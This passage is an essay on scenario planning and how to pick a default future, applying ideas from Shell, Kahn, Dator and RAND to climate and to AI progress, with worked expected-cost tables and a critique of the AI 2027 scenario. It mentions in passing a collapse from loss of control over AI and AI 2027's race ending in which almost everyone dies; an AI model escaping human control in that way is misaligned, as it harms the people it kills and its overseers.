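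A future can deserve a great deal of study even if it is a poor baseline. Van Vuuren and colleagues kept a high scenario, with emissions "as high as plausible", for studying severe risks. They gave no probabilities, because any estimate would depend on judgements that researchers don't share. The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* warns that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of at least 4°C at about 2 percent even in the medium scenario, because the climate may be more sensitive than expected.

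### Does an explosion baseline encourage a race?

*AI 2027* raises a similar worry. Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, argues that a prominent forecast helps shape the future it describes (*The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an interview with the magazine Reboot). She thinks the scenario's smooth story and emphasis on forecasting skill make the outcome seem inevitable, which discourages people who might otherwise try to change it. Her interviewer compared the danger to the early Cold War. Officials who assume that a rival wants to escalate will interpret whatever it does as escalation, and their response may cause the escalation they expected.

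An official who reads about China stealing an American model in the scenario could conclude that the United States has to go faster, even though almost everyone dies in the race ending. Nobody has shown that the scenario has had this effect, and AI companies and the two governments were competing before it appeared.

The *AI 2027* team denied any such aim. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes their footnote: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Huang reports that Kokotajlo told her the team did not expect to influence events much, and that its policy proposals would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default. The expectation of little influence has held up poorly, since almost a million people visited the website within weeks, according to the team.

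The second part is more persuasive. A warning that AI might be dangerous gives officials little to prepare for, whereas a story about a stolen model shows them why security matters. The team compared its work to the American military's war games over Taiwan. Players in such games can usually try different responses, but readers of a published story see only the ones its writers chose. Huang objects that *AI 2027* makes human extinction depend on whether a committee votes 6–4 or 4–6. She would have preferred the team to identify points where people could change the outcome, and to publish its recommendations with the scenario.

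The recommendations came fifteen months later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Publishing them with the scenario would probably have made readers less likely to take the race as advice. A writer can also say that the default assumes nobody intervenes. Otherwise, if people heed the warning and prevent the outcome, the scenario will look like a failed forecast.

### The likeliest future and the one to prepare for

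Forecasts that are usually accurate can fail when people most need them. Wack cites a study by Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who checked the records of the best-known American economic forecasters from 1970 on. They did quite well for more than half of the period but made large errors on four occasions, mostly when the economy changed direction. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was 2.1 percent growth in output for 1982. Output instead fell by 1.8 percent in a deep recession, so a company that trusted the forecasters because they were usually right would have been misled.

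Whether an organisation should prepare for a break depends on the break's probability and on what is at stake. Suppose preparing costs 10 and a break would cost an unprepared organisation 200. If the probability of a break is p, preparing saves 200p on average, which exceeds 10 when p is above 5 percent. The organisation should then prepare even if its baseline of continuity has a 90 percent chance of being right.

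This assumes that preparation prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction f of it, preparation is worthwhile when p is greater than 10 ÷ (200 × f).

| Share of the loss averted | Loss averted | Preparing pays if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 5% |
| Half | 100 | 10% |
| A quarter | 50 | 20% |
| A twentieth | 10 | Never |

The period also matters. With the 3 percent yearly chance of a break used earlier for Kahn's projection, the chance over two years is about 6 percent. A preparation that averts the whole loss saves 6 a year on average, so it's worth buying if it costs 10 once and lasts at least two years, but not if it costs 10 every year.

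Some preparations make the break itself more likely, which is the fear about racing to build powerful AI. Suppose a dangerous break has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 200, and spending 10 on preparation would halve that loss. Without preparation, the expected loss is 40. With it, the total expected cost is 30, which is the 10 spent plus a 20 percent chance of losing 100. But if preparing raises the probability of the break to 30 percent, the total rises to 40 and the benefit disappears. Building the most powerful AI first might raise the probability in this way, but protecting hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks is much less likely to do so.

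The calculation is easy to abuse, because a writer can justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough loss. If the loss were 200,000 instead of 200, preparing would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.005 percent. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely. An organisation with a limited budget also has to compare one preparation with others. The threshold is most useful when the estimated probability is far above or far below it.

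### Can a writer do without a default?

If the case for preparing doesn't depend on which future is most likely, a writer might prefer not to choose a default. Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, sorted people's images of the future into four types. In continued growth, the economy and technology keep expanding. In collapse, society breaks down to a much lower level. In discipline, people organise their lives around a shared purpose or limit, often to avoid collapse. In transformation, technology or new beliefs fundamentally change life, and perhaps people themselves.

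A planner who uses this method writes a scenario of each type about the same subject and takes all four equally seriously. For AI, continued growth could resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology, and transformation could be an intelligence explosion. Discipline could be an agreement between governments like the one in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Collapse could follow from a war or a loss of control over AI. The method makes it hard to leave out an unwelcome future, such as the stagnation that Kahn and Wiener kept out of all eight canonical variations.

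The main fault of giving the four types equal attention is that planners can come to treat them as equally likely. If a planner gave each type a 25 percent chance, any preparation that fully protected against collapse would be worth buying if it cost less than a quarter of the loss collapse would cause. That would justify enormous spending based only on a classification. The types are also very broad. Transformation, for example, covers both an explosion next year and one in 2055.

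In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND describe what became known as robust decision making, which starts from the plan instead of the future. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan in a very large number of futures, each with different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the plan does badly, revise it, and test it again. They often measure failure by regret, which is how much worse the plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. These plans often include changes to make if particular warning signs appear.

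Shell did something similar by hand after its 1972 scenarios. According to Wack, Shell asked its major refining and marketing companies to check their current strategies against two scenarios with an oil disruption and one in which the world muddled through.

An example shows how the method works and where it can fail. Suppose an organisation has three plans and faces three possible futures. The figures are total costs, including any losses.

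| Plan | No break | Break with warning | Sudden break | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Prepare fully now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare a little, then more if signs appear | 3 | 15 | 150 | 140 |

Full preparation has the smallest maximum regret. If the analyst leaves out the sudden break, the gradual plan becomes the best of the three, because its largest regret falls to 5. The answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. If a model has no way for AI to speed up research, a computer can vary the growth rate a million times without producing an intelligence explosion. The analyst has then assumed continuity without choosing it as a default.

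Several groups have published sets of AI scenarios with no central case. In the OECD's scenarios for 2030, for example, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Readers who aren't given probabilities will assign their own, and many will presumably treat "continues" as the default because it sounds like the middle case.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research as a whole at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The Centre's team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest by similarity. It left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely downloadable but cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This is a sensible way to choose what officials should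 think about, but it means readers can't infer how likely misuse is from how often it occurs in the scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". This is consistent with calling the first of its five scenarios "Plateau", because the Centre expects even today's AI to change work and institutions as it spreads. But in the better of that scenario's two endings, people increasingly see AI as just another tool by 2029, which is close to what most readers would call business as usual.

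"Plateau" is useful because it lists what would have to happen for progress to slow: companies run out of good training data, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses take years to adopt AI, and investors lose patience. In the scenario, shortages of data and money nearly halt progress by late 2026. What actually happened in 2026 was very different, so a planner should now give this scenario much less weight, at least on its original dates. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who wrote the paper version, wanted the five scenarios to inform decisions without predicting a single outcome. But they didn't assign starting probabilities, so readers have none to revise when a scenario stops matching events.

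### A worked choice: AI over three years and over thirty

Suppose a writer in December 2026 has to choose a default for the pace of AI progress. The writer could apply Wack's test, which Shell used on its "three-miracles" scenario, and list what would have to happen for each future to come true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, argued similarly in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and that the race ending is the only realistic one presented. To apply the test fairly, the writer has to look for miracles in every candidate, including an intelligence explosion.

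| Condition | For the recent growth rate to continue | For an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | Hiring keeps its pace, or AI makes up for slower hiring | AI takes over nearly all the work, including deciding what to try |
| Difficulty of new ideas | Rises just fast enough to cancel the gains from extra labour | Rises more slowly than that |
| Computing power | Companies keep buying many more chips | Chips don't hold up experiments, or AI learns to need far fewer |
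| Outside shocks | None big enough to stop investment for long | None before the explosion is well under way |
| Government and company policy | No large deliberate slowdown | No large deliberate slowdown |

Outside shocks could disrupt either future. A blogger named Yitzi wrote an alternative to *AI 2027* in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the explosion into the next decade. The *AI 2027* team replied with an example in which a crash, a war and public unrest each had a 30 percent chance of happening. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is about 34 percent. The risk of such shocks is a reason to expect slower progress, but not a reason to favour steady growth over an explosion.

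It may even favour the explosion slightly. If those risks were spread evenly over three years, a one-year process would avoid all of them about 70 percent of the time. The team expects an explosion to take about a year, and thinks private demonstrations to investors would sustain funding for that long. But a shock could prevent the explosion from starting.

The condition on research labour is harder to satisfy. The blogger Steve Newman pointed out that the team expected superintelligence to take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. To fit a hundred years of work into one, no more than 1 percent of the work can continue at its old speed, even if AI does the rest instantly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an AI better than the best human researchers would speed up all of the work, though a shortage of computing power could still matter.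 He guessed that the best employees of AI companies use computing power about ten times as well as the median employee, and that AI could eventually use it a hundred times as well as the best. The first guess is plausible, but the second extrapolates from differences among people to a level far beyond any person.

Steady growth also becomes implausible if it has to last long enough. If AI companies kept expanding their research staff 2.4-fold a year, a staff of 1,000 would reach about 14,000 in three years, which is difficult but possible. In about eighteen years, it would exceed the world's population. Well before then, continued growth would depend on AI doing the research.

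The earlier model of AI software, in which progress speeds up if k is positive, shows how much the result then depends on the horizon. The table assumes that AI does all the research from the start and that software initially improves 2.5-fold a year.

| Feedback | Improvement after 3 years | Improvement after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (k = −0.3) | About 9-fold | About 2,300-fold |
| Neutral (k = 0) | About 16-fold | Nearly a trillionfold |
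| Strong (k = 0.3) | About 95-fold | Reaches its limits after about four years |

Over three years, weak and neutral feedback give results within a factor of two of each other, so choosing the wrong one matters little. Strong feedback already makes a large difference by then, but in practice the gap would probably open later because people still do some of the research. Over thirty years, the three cases give very different results. Neutral feedback is also the least likely of the three to last that long, because two opposing forces would have to stay balanced the whole time.

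The same caution applies to the time horizon of AI on coding tasks. If it kept doubling at its recent rate, it would exceed the age of the universe in about fifteen years. The growth has to slow, or the measure has to become meaningless, long before the thirty years are over.

**For a three-year scenario**, a reasonable default is that progress continues at its recent, fast rate. In 2026, AI agents still struggled to choose research directions and recognise failed ideas, so the explosion's first condition had not yet been met. The choice is close, and a writer who finds the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts convincing should make the explosion the default. Whichever default they choose, writers should publish the odds of the other outcome and revise them every few months. AI Impacts' low base rate for technological jumps is little help here, because most of the technologies it studied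 did not speed up their own development.

**For a thirty-year scenario**, the default should be that the present growth rate ends at some unspecified date. Shell's planners did much the same in 1973, when they made the oil disruption their baseline without knowing when it would come. The writer then needs two main branches, one in which feedback speeds progress up enormously and one in which progress slows. Most estimates of the returns to AI research slightly favour the first, but they rest on only a few years of data and are weak evidence about the 2040s.

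The consequences of error can outweigh all of this. Suppose a city and a government both accept the three-year default and give an explosion a 20 percent chance. The city is choosing office software and could spend 10 points on a more flexible contract to avoid a 20-point loss. This is worthwhile only if the chance of an explosion is above 50 percent, so the city should plan for continuity. The government could spend 10 points to avert half of a 200-point loss, which lowers its threshold to 10 percent, so it should prepare for an explosion.

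Over thirty years, the government also has to decide when to start preparing. If staying prepared costs 10 a year and averts half the loss, the spending equals the benefit after ten years. Starting now is therefore a mistake if the break comes in the twentieth year, unless the preparations take that long to build. It is cheaper to start with the preparations that take longest and add the rest when AI begins to meet the conditions for an explosion, provided those signs appear early enough to act on.
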